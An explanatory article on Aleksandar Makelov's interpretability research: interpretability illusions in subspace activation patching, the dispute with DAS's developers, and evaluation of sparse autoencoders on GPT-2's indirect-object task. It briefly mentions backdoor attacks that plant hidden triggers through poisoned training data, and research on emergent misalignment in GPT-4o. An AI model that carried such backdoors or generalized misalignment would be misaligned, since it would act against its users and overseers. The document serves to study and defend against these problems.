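# Aleksandar Makelov on rigor, ground truth and validation in mechanistic interpretability

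## Makelov's work and the methods it tests

Aleksandar Makelov is a machine learning researcher who works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the steps it computes internally. Makelov's papers in this field mostly test its methods, checking whether techniques that seem to have located something inside a language model really have.

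Makelov studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard, then earned a doctorate at MIT under Aleksander Mądry. The thesis, *Towards machine learning models robust to adversarial examples and backdoor attacks* (2022), covers two kinds of attack. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker changes slightly so that the model misjudges them. In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. The thesis presents the first defense against adversarial examples with non-trivial robustness to an adaptive adversary, one who adjusts the attack to the defense. One can read Makelov's later work as a continuation of this, because a search optimized to pass a test will find whatever passes, which may not be what the researcher was looking for.

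Makelov moved into interpretability through SERI MATS, a mentored research program in AI safety, working under Neel Nanda. By June 2025 Makelov was at OpenAI. Makelov co-wrote OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) and is listed as a core contributor to the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines GPT-4o's internals to find out why training the model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

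Makelov wrote two of the papers that matter most here with Georg Lange and Nanda. The earlier one, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), credits Nanda with the original idea and with the small worked example that closes this section. Lange ran most of the experiments on GPT-2's handling of names, while Makelov developed the results on factual recall and wrote most of the text. Atticus Geiger was added as a co-author on the version published at the ICLR conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). He had led the development of distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the methods that the paper warns about.

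All this work addresses the same question. If a researcher changes something inside a model and the output changes as predicted, what else must the researcher show before concluding that the model itself uses the thing that was changed? The question matters because people make such edits both to steer a model and to learn how it works, and an edit that steers the model as intended can still mislead them about how it works.

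### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each stage of processing, as a list of numbers called an activation. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of these experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activations have 768 dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, for instance that a name has already appeared in the sentence. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. To measure how strongly an activation expresses the feature, researchers project the activation onto that direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

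A good deal of evidence suggests that features lie along directions that mix many entries of the list, and that models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. If so, researchers can't find features by checking the entries one by one. There are infinitely many candidate directions, so researchers need a way to pick some out and then a way to test the ones they pick.

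Where in the model one looks also matters. GPT-2 is a transformer, and its components pass information to each other through the residual stream, the running sum of everything earlier layers have written at a given token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the conventions that Makelov and colleagues follow in describing the stream. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its output to it. Because layers only add, what layer 7 writes can reach layer 9 even if layer 8 does nothing with it.

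Layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP layers work on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer expands the 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_{out}$, to produce 768 numbers for the residual stream.

The layer's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through that matrix. Because the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, it must send a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, to zero. Changing an activation by any amount within that subspace has no effect on anything after the layer.

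### Finding directions without labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular way to pick out candidate directions. An SAE is a separate network, shallower than the model, that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations using only a few directions from a large set. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an SAE with 2.1 million directions on GPT-4o.

In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, the SAE first turns an activation $a$ into a list of strengths $f$, one for each direction:

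$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a direction is either off or active to some positive degree. The SAE then adds up its directions, each multiplied by its strength, to get the reconstruction:

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the learned directions, and a latent is a direction together with its strength. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the sum of two terms over many activations. The first is the squared error between $a$ and $\hat{a}$. The second is $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, the total of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes having many latents active at once. A larger $\lambda$ makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstructions worse. The directions must all have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty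 without making the descriptions sparser, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Neither term measures whether a direction is meaningful. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations sparsely are also the ones the model uses, and they often do look interpretable. But Makelov and colleagues point out that nobody can check the learned directions against the true features, because anyone who knew the true features wouldn't need an SAE. They instead built a supervised feature dictionary, a set of directions derived from labeled inputs, to compare the learned directions against.

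### Patching

Activation patching tests whether part of a model matters for a behavior. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find which component supplies the location, researchers run the model on that sentence and save the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

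Whole components are a coarse unit, though, if features are directions within them. Subspace patching applies the same idea to part of an activation. Take a direction $v$ of length one, and let $\mathrm{act}_A$ and $\mathrm{act}_B$ be the component's activations on the two inputs, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ their projections onto $v$. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

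The patched activation has A's value along $v$ and B's value along every direction at right angles to $v$. If $v$ is the direction that carries the location, the patch overwrites the location and leaves the rest of the sentence's representation unchanged.

The patch can change the output in the intended way only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ can affect the model's output. If the inputs don't differ along $v$, $p_A - p_B$ is about zero and the patch does nothing. A direction that the model uses to carry the feature meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues challenge the natural assumption that any direction meeting both conditions must be one the model uses.

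The assumption matters most when the search for a direction is automated. DAS uses gradient descent to adjust $v$ until patching along it changes the behavior as desired. Its objective depends only on the model's predictions, so a direction that the model uses scores no better than one that merely has the same effect when patched.

### A task with a known circuit

Detecting a method's mistakes requires a case where something is already known about the right answer. Much of this work uses indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

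Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Their circuit (the set of components that carry out the task) has 26 attention heads in seven classes, two of which matter most here. Four S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, write a signal into the residual stream at the last word. The "S" stands for the subject, the repeated name, and the signal mainly encodes which of the two name positions to ignore. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other position, and copy the name there to the output.

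In the sentence above, "John" is the second of the two names, so the signal amounts to "ignore the second name". Swapping the names, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", changes the signal to "ignore the first name", although the right answer is still "Mary". The signal is therefore a feature with two possible values, which one direction could plausibly carry. A candidate direction is also easy to test, because patching it from one version of the sentence into the other should make the name movers attend to the wrong name and copy "John".

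Researchers usually score such patches by the logit difference, the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. In the data that Makelov and colleagues used, it averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other, and it is positive in over 99% of examples. Several heads contribute to the position signal, so changing one contribution may lower the logit difference without making it negative. A count of right and wrong answers would miss this partial effect.

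*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this small task on GPT-2 small, for practical reasons. The answer is a single token, the sentences come from templates whose names, places and objects researchers can vary freely, the model gets some of the sentences wrong, and there are earlier findings to compare with.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported is strong evidence about how GPT-2 small does the task, but it isn't a known ground truth. They found it largely through causal interventions, the family of methods that includes patching, and when they tested it against three criteria, they reported that gaps remained. Some later work supports the general picture. *Talking Heads* studied two language models and found that layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read, and that one such mechanism selectively inhibits items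 in the context.

### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

The argument against trusting a successful patch needs only a network with three hidden units. It takes a number $x$ as input and multiplies it by the weights $(1, 0, 1)$ to get the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$. It then multiplies those by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$ and adds up:

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

So the network copies its input to its output through the third unit alone. The first unit also holds $x$ but has an output weight of zero, and the second has a large output weight but is always zero.

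Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching the third unit alone gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as one would hope. But suppose a search had proposed a different direction, the sum of the first two units, which at length one is $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, they differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, and the formula gives

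$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, 0\right) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$, so judged by behavior, this patch is as good as the correct one. But the third unit, which carries the signal, still has its original value of 1. The extra 4 came through the second unit, which is never active when the network runs normally.

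Makelov and colleagues call the first unit a disconnected direction, because setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call the second a dormant direction. It hardly varies across inputs, so swapping in values from other inputs changes nothing, but some other value would change the output. Neither could have produced the effect alone. Patching only the first unit gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1 because that unit doesn't affect it. Patching only the second replaces a zero with a zero. Patching both units, each with its own value from the other input, also gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1.

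The patch has an effect because $v$ combines both units in a single direction. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and because $v$ points partly along the dormant unit, the patch moves some of that difference into the dormant unit, where it can affect the output. If $v$ has weight $a$ on the disconnected unit and $b$ on the dormant one, the dormant unit receives $4ab$. When $v$ has length one, that product is largest when the two weights are equal, so a search for the strongest effect will favor equal weights.

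The same algebra carries over to an MLP layer, where $W_{out}$ guarantees a huge supply of disconnected directions. Mix one of these equally with a dormant direction and patch along the result, and the layer's output changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_A - d_B)\,W_{out}\,v_{\text{dormant}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the projections of the two activations onto the disconnected direction. The formula also suggests a way to detect the problem. Remove from $v$ whatever part $W_{out}$ sends to zero, and patch along what remains. If the model was using the direction, the effect should survive, and if the effect came from a mix of this kind it should mostly vanish.

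The paper acknowledges that the labels in the toy example depend on the choice of axes. If the axes of the hidden space are rotated so that $v$ is one of them, the activation along $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, the output weight along it is $\sqrt{2}$, and the product is $x$. In these axes, $v$ carries the signal, and the old third unit is a mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic equally well. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix the hidden values of an MLP layer with the residual stream that runs past it, and these are separate parts of the model. Calling the patch an illusion therefore depends on taking the model's components as the right units for an explanation.

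## The patching illusion in GPT-2 and the dispute over it

To test whether the toy network's problem arises in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues needed a place where the search for a direction should fail. They chose the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the position signal in the IOI task, and the name mover heads, which read it. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out the circuit, they found no significant contribution from this MLP. The signal seems to bypass it through the residual stream.

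Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the last word of the sentence, once on the hidden values of that MLP layer and once on the residual stream just after layer 8. Each time, they searched for a single direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, places and objects, so a direction couldn't succeed by fitting the details of particular sentences.

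Their main score is the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference. At 0% the patch leaves the difference unchanged on average, and above 100% the model tends to give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A negative score means the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

| What the patch replaces | Cut in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
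| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

### A direction in a layer that seems to do nothing

Patching along the MLP direction cuts the logit difference almost in half, although patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, slightly helps the model. Removing the part of the direction that $W_{out}$ sends to zero eliminates most of this drop. That part can't influence anything on its own, so the patch must work through it in the way the toy example describes.

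Other measurements fit this account. The disconnected and connected parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that gives the strongest effect. The disconnected part separates the two name orders much better than the connected part does. The layer's normal output along the direction that the name movers read hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends on the order strongly, with the opposite sign.

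Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions, in case the layer represents position in a larger subspace that a single direction captures badly. The effect rose to 62%, but fell to 17% when they patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate directions, so that variation in one could no longer affect the other. The same change in the residual stream left the effect about the same, at 200% against 190%.

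In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden values of an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that the layer's outputs had the usual size. They left the real layer in place so that the model would still produce sensible text, and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer.

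A successful search in the trained layer is therefore not evidence that the layer uses position, though it may, because the same search succeeds where there is no learned computation to find. The search succeeds because of the layer's location, where its input already contains the position signal and its output can reach the name movers.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same in any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer can write to almost any direction in the stream, because $W_{out}$ has full rank. Its hidden values also retain most of the information in the stream. In one test, the researchers added or subtracted a random direction at 1% of the activation's usual size, and a simple classifier used the hidden values to identify which they had done with 87% accuracy. These conditions are therefore common, though Makelov and colleagues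 demonstrated the illusion in only two settings.

### A direction that survives the same tests

The residual stream result shows that DAS can also find a direction the model actually uses. Makelov and colleagues had to adapt the removal test, because no direction in the stream is disconnected from everything that comes later. In place of all later components, they considered only the three main name mover heads, and removed the part of the direction that those heads' query matrices (the weights that help determine where a head attends) map to zero. This barely weakened the patch.

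They also looked for the direction with a second method, which doesn't optimize the model's answer. They computed which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and averaged it over many sentences. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one from DAS, where 1 means identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03. Patching along this new direction cuts the logit difference by 111.5%.

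Next they asked which components write to the DAS direction. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts to it depending on the order of the names, as expected from the known circuit. Directions trained on only some of those heads were similar. They also looked at where the direction was most active on ordinary web text and how removing it there changed the name movers' attention.

These checks are stronger evidence than the high score because they connect the direction to components that other experiments had already implicated. But they assume that the published circuit is roughly right.

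Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and checking a direction's effect inside the model as well as on the output. At a given token, every earlier component has to write into the residual stream, so no earlier signal can bypass a patch there. Signals can bypass a patch in an MLP layer because the residual stream carries them around the layer.

### Editing a fact without finding it

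The second case is factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model knew and trained a separate DAS direction in the MLP layers for each pair. Patching along these directions very often changed the answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

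This bears on a popular way of editing models. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by adding a simple term to the output matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W'_{out} = W_{out} + a b^\top$$

For a hidden activation $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector $b$ picks out the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $a$ pushes the model toward the new answer. The edit is rank-1, meaning that the change to the output lies along $a$ for every input. Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

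Makelov and colleagues explain this by comparing the edit with an intervention that removes an activation's component along a vector $v$. That intervention adds $-(v \cdot x)\,W_{out}v$ to the layer's output. For this to imitate ROME, $W_{out}v$ must point along $a$, and $v \cdot x$ must track $-b \cdot x$, up to scale. The first condition constrains only the connected part of $v$, which pushes the output toward the new answer. The disconnected part remains free, and it makes $v$ respond to the right subject.

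In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar on every measure the researchers used, including how much probability the new answer gained. When they removed the disconnected part, the imitation achieved less than a thousandth of the possible gain. Conversely, they proved that for any patch along a single direction in an MLP layer, there is a rank-1 edit that changes the layer's output at that token in exactly the same way.

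An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway isn't a fault in ROME. The result shows only that the edit would probably have worked whether or not the fact was stored in that layer, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the fact was stored. The comparison is also approximate, because the imitating intervention lets $v$ have any length and involves no second input, so it isn't strictly a patch. The researchers also didn't test whether related facts changed.

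### What the word "illusion" assumes

Calling something an illusion implies that there is a true explanation to compare it with. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define. They also discuss a rival reading of their result, in which the MLP layer does contain subspaces that carry the position signal, but their contributions cancel out. Patching the whole layer would then change nothing, but patching one subspace would stop the contributions from cancelling out.

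This is algebraically possible because if the sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction pushes the output one way, their difference pushes it the other way by the same amount. Makelov and colleagues think this reading is less likely, partly because of the random-weights result and partly because near-perfect cancellation seems unlikely to be common. They add that if their argument is right, almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction. It would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task, since the circuits researchers have found usually involve few components.

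These are arguments about plausibility. Researchers have seen partial cancellation between whole attention heads, including in the IOI circuit. The preference for the first reading also depends on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues defend this choice on the reasonable grounds that the two seem to have different functions. Attention heads matter most in tasks like IOI, and MLP layers seem to matter more for recalling facts and common word pairs.

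### The reply from the developers of DAS

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues accepted much of the algebra in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, but objected to calling the result an illusion. They argue that activations vary with the input and that this variation can fall along directions that later weights ignore, so a perfectly good distributed representation can have a large disconnected part. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLP layers, but call it a fact about the geometry of representations and potentially interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

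The preprint responds with the plausibility arguments above, the strongest of which is the random-weights test. If a random layer yields the same finding, it's hard to see how the finding could be evidence about the structure the model learned in training. It does show something about what an intervention can do to the model, which matters for steering, but the aim here was to explain how the model does the task.

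Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. They judge a direction by how often patching it produces the predicted answer. Patching the MLP direction does so 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage cut in the logit difference can mislead, because a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a cut of about 50% even though the change is trivial.

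That example is far from the actual case. The model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and a cut of 46.7% brings them down to roughly 6 to 1. One would also expect few answers to flip because several heads share the position signal.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this explanation. When they ran DAS on the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, including the two that the original circuit analysis had identified as important. An important head can therefore score about the same on their measure as an apparently unimportant layer.

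Wu and colleagues are right that a researcher who insisted on a high flip rate wouldn't have been fooled by the MLP direction. In the factual recall experiment, however, the patches did flip the answers. Wu and colleagues object to this design because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one particular answer.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that those directions represent a general feature such as location. It doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and templates for testing. It also barely weakens the argument about ROME, because ROME itself edits one fact at a time.

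### Checking the reply's toy calculation

Wu and colleagues' most pointed argument is that even the correct direction in the toy network fails the removal test. The output weights there are $(0, 2, 1)$, and the third unit carries the signal, so the correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Putting this shortened vector into the patching formula preserves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

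The arithmetic is correct, but the same procedure removes less of the illusory direction's effect. Removing the disconnected part of $(1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$ leaves $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{5}(0, 2, 1)$, which keeps 40% of the effect and gives an output of 2.6.

Nor is this the test that Makelov and colleagues define. They patch along the line that the remaining vector spans, which means rescaling it to length one. In the toy network both remainders lie on the same line, and both become $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Patching from $x'$ into $x$ then changes the output by

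$$(x' - x)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\cdot\sqrt{5} = x' - x$$

which is the full effect. Both directions keep 100%, so the test can't separate them here. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that normalizing the vectors would make the apparent illusion even larger, but in fact it removes it.

The toy network is unusual because it has a single output, so removing the disconnected directions leaves only one line. In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ leaves 768 dimensions, and different directions will generally have different connected parts. The general point about geometry still holds, since the correct direction in the toy network does have a large disconnected part. But a direction can have a large disconnected part and still pass the test. If $v$ points along the whole difference between the two activations, patching along $v$ changes the layer's output by $W_{out}(\mathrm{act}_A - \mathrm{act}_B)$, and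 so does patching along its connected part alone.

### Geiger's two signatures

Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the ICLR 2024 version of the original paper. In the preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda had thanked him for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative", and Wu and colleagues thanked the three of them for comments on a draft of the reply.

The conference version keeps the word "illusion" in its title, along with the main IOI results, the random-weights test and the advice, but its framing is milder. The preprint's abstract says that the aims of changing behavior and finding the features behind it "diverge". In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues write that "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions can produce illusions, and that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. This brings their position somewhat closer to the reply's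 complaint about single pairs of facts. The main text no longer includes the discussion of what a ground truth explanation would be or the comparison with ROME across layers 20 to 35.

### Later tests of learned directions

Researchers still use DAS, and some interpret its scores in the way Makelov and colleagues warn against. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) searches the residual stream, as they recommend, but takes a high rate of answers that match the hypothesis's predictions to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

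Whether that is safe depends on how often a patch in the residual stream works for the wrong reason. The bottleneck argument covers only what comes before the patch, and later components may still react to a value they never normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats dormant directions as part of the wider problem of interventions pushing activations outside the range that real inputs produce.

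Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so they don't change the models' behavior there, and switching them off shows which patches depended on them. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", when they trained DAS with the pathways present, 81–100% of its successful patches got more than half of their margin from the pathways. This result holds for the three kinds of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their usual range. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from its natural neighbors didn't detect these cases, and on this task it did worse than chance.

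So a search will use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists, even in the residual stream. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two unmodified Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the signal. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of activations is unusual. Because they patched only the residual stream, the low figures aren't evidence against the original finding about MLP layers.

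Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, instead ask how patching a learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the MLP layer of GPT-2 small, patching the DAS direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation has an effect of −8%, so everything outside the direction should contribute about −55%. Some cancellation follows from the arithmetic, so finding it doesn't show that the model uses two opposing signals.

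Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objectives keep rewarding larger effects, so the search favors directions that overshoot. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of swapping the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. In the models they tested, DAS with the usual objective had a larger effect than the whole-activation patch at most sites, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect. They propose reporting the whole-activation patch as the reference for every learned direction.

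By that standard, even the well-supported residual stream direction scores too high, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole stream. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it isolates the position signal, and the case for it depends on its match with what the name movers read and on which heads write to it.

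## Testing sparse autoencoders against features built from known concepts

The results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to judge than those of DAS because SAEs learn from activations alone, while DAS searches for a direction with a chosen effect on behavior.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations*, Makelov and colleagues argue that the usual measures of SAE quality have only a conjectured link to the features a model uses. The most common measure is how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations with a given number of active latents. For example, on the IOI task, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order would need about 100,000 latents, but it could rebuild almost any activation with just one active. Its score would be close to ideal even though none of its latents would stand for the name "Mary".

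Other ways of testing sparse autoencoders also have limits. Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts may differ from the many that activate it weakly. Toy models have known features because researchers generate the data, but real activations may have a different structure.

### Building features from attributes

Makelov and colleagues build their own standard, a supervised feature dictionary, from three attributes of each IOI prompt: the name that appears once (the indirect object, IO), the repeated name (the subject, S), and which of the two comes first (Pos).

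Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To get the feature for "the indirect object is Mary" in some attention head, they average the head's activations over all prompts where Mary is the indirect object, and subtract the average over all prompts. The subjects, places and orders vary independently of the indirect object, so they average out, and what remains is the difference that Mary makes. They compute "the subject is John" and "the indirect object comes first" in the same way. The rebuilt activation is the overall average plus these three vectors:

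$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{IO first}}$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, except that each feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent. If a linear classifier can't detect an attribute in the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grows, so adding an irrelevant attribute does little harm. When attributes aren't independent, the averages mix their effects, so Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

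An average picks up any difference between prompts, including differences along disconnected directions, which don't affect the model's output, so the features also need causal tests.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The sufficiency test replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Makelov and colleagues do this for whole groups of heads with the same role, such as all the S-Inhibition heads, because a single head has too little effect.

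A reconstruction could pass this test and still miss a second copy of the same information. The necessity test looks for such leftovers by keeping only the average and the reconstruction error:

$$a \leftarrow \bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$$

If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as it does when the average alone replaces the activation.

The supervised features passed both tests. SAEs trained on IOI prompts mostly passed too, though they used up to about 25 active latents per activation, compared with three for the supervised features. SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of general web text, did not pass. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the IOI prompts fit the task better.

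That's plausible, but many of the web-trained SAEs were weak. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead (almost never activated), and most of the SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the model's performance on web text itself. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune them exhaustively, so the result shows that the tests can detect differences between SAEs, but it is weaker evidence about web-trained SAEs as a class.

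As a further check on the supervised features, Makelov and his coauthors broke down how a name mover head in layer 10 decides where to attend. Only a few interactions between features were far from zero, and the published circuit predicts most of them. They also found a new one, in which the head also suppresses attention to the indirect object's name, so it has to rely on the order of the names to choose between them. This is better evidence than reconstruction that the model uses the features, because it connects them to a particular step in the computation.

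### Scoring what a latent means

An SAE's latents come without labels. To interpret one, Makelov and colleagues compare the prompts that activate it with the prompts that fit a description, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision $P$ is the share of activating prompts that fit the description, recall $R$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent, and the F1 score combines them:

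$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They tried many descriptions for each latent, including groups of up to ten names, and kept the best. Many latents scored above 0.8, which requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.67, and the descriptions generally matched the known roles of the heads. This held even for the web-trained SAEs that failed the reconstruction tests, so an SAE can have sensible-looking latents and still lose much of the information the model needs.

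The score ignores how strongly a latent activates, so a latent that is weakly active everywhere but strongly active for Mary gets a low score. Narrow latents also score low. One with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores about 0.04, though it carries some information. For common attributes, the score can be too high. Each name order covers about half the prompts, so a latent that is always active scores 0.67 for either of them. Trying many descriptions also raises the best score somewhat by chance. Makelov and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

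### Two ways that training goes wrong

Makelov and colleagues could tell which features their SAEs missed because they had a standard to compare against. The layer 10 name mover's queries, the vectors that determine where it attends, contain both the indirect-object name and the subject name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The researchers trained SAEs on these queries over a wide range of settings, with up to 8,192 latents and more training prompts than there are combinations of attributes. The best SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for about 85% of the 216 indirect-object names, but no SAE had one for more than 22 subject names, or about 10%.

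They call this occlusion. The indirect-object features had slightly larger magnitudes on average. To test whether this was responsible, they subtracted a growing fraction of each of those features from the activations and trained new SAEs. The number of latents for subject names rose steadily as they subtracted more. Because nothing else about the activations had changed, this is good evidence that magnitude contributes to occlusion.

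A toy model with random vectors of matching lengths produced the same pattern. The gap shrank and eventually disappeared at lower F1 thresholds, so the smaller features may be present in the latents in a less pure form.

The second effect, over-splitting, concerns the order of the names. The order has only two values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning. Latents from different random seeds and training sets were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

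Makelov and colleagues reproduced over-splitting with points in 100 dimensions scattered around two centers, each at distance 2 from zero. An SAE with 1,000 randomly drawn latents achieved a lower total loss than the desired solution of two latents, one per center, at every sparsity penalty they compared. They didn't fit the random SAE to a sample, so more data wouldn't reverse the result.

This is probably because the scatter has an expected squared length of 100, while the centers contribute only 4. Two latents can record which group a point belongs to, but they leave nearly all the scatter unexplained, and extra latents can capture some of it. So the training objective can itself favor splitting a simple concept. Makelov and colleagues add that such splitting isn't necessarily a failure, since a single feature for name order may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

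### What the standard takes for granted

The main objection is that people chose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues reply that they based the choice on the published circuit and that the activations constrain it. When they described prompts by the first, second and third name instead, the reconstructions were poor. When they allowed each name to have a different feature in each position, the reconstructions hardly changed. On average, the simpler scheme accounted for 91–100% of the variance in these more flexible reconstructions.

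They also don't require latents to match the supervised features one for one. For example, a model might represent "Mary" as a large vector for female names plus a small correction. Neither vector has to point in the same direction as the supervised feature, but together they would have the same effect. The sufficiency and necessity tests for SAEs don't use the attributes, but the F1 scores and the findings of occlusion and over-splitting do. Occlusion is more worrying than over-splitting because the missing subject names demonstrably affect the model's answer.

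Another objection is that the sentences come from three templates. Makelov and colleagues extended the method to a year-comparison task and a small model trained on children's stories, mostly to test editing, but they admit these tasks are "still somewhat contrived/templatic".

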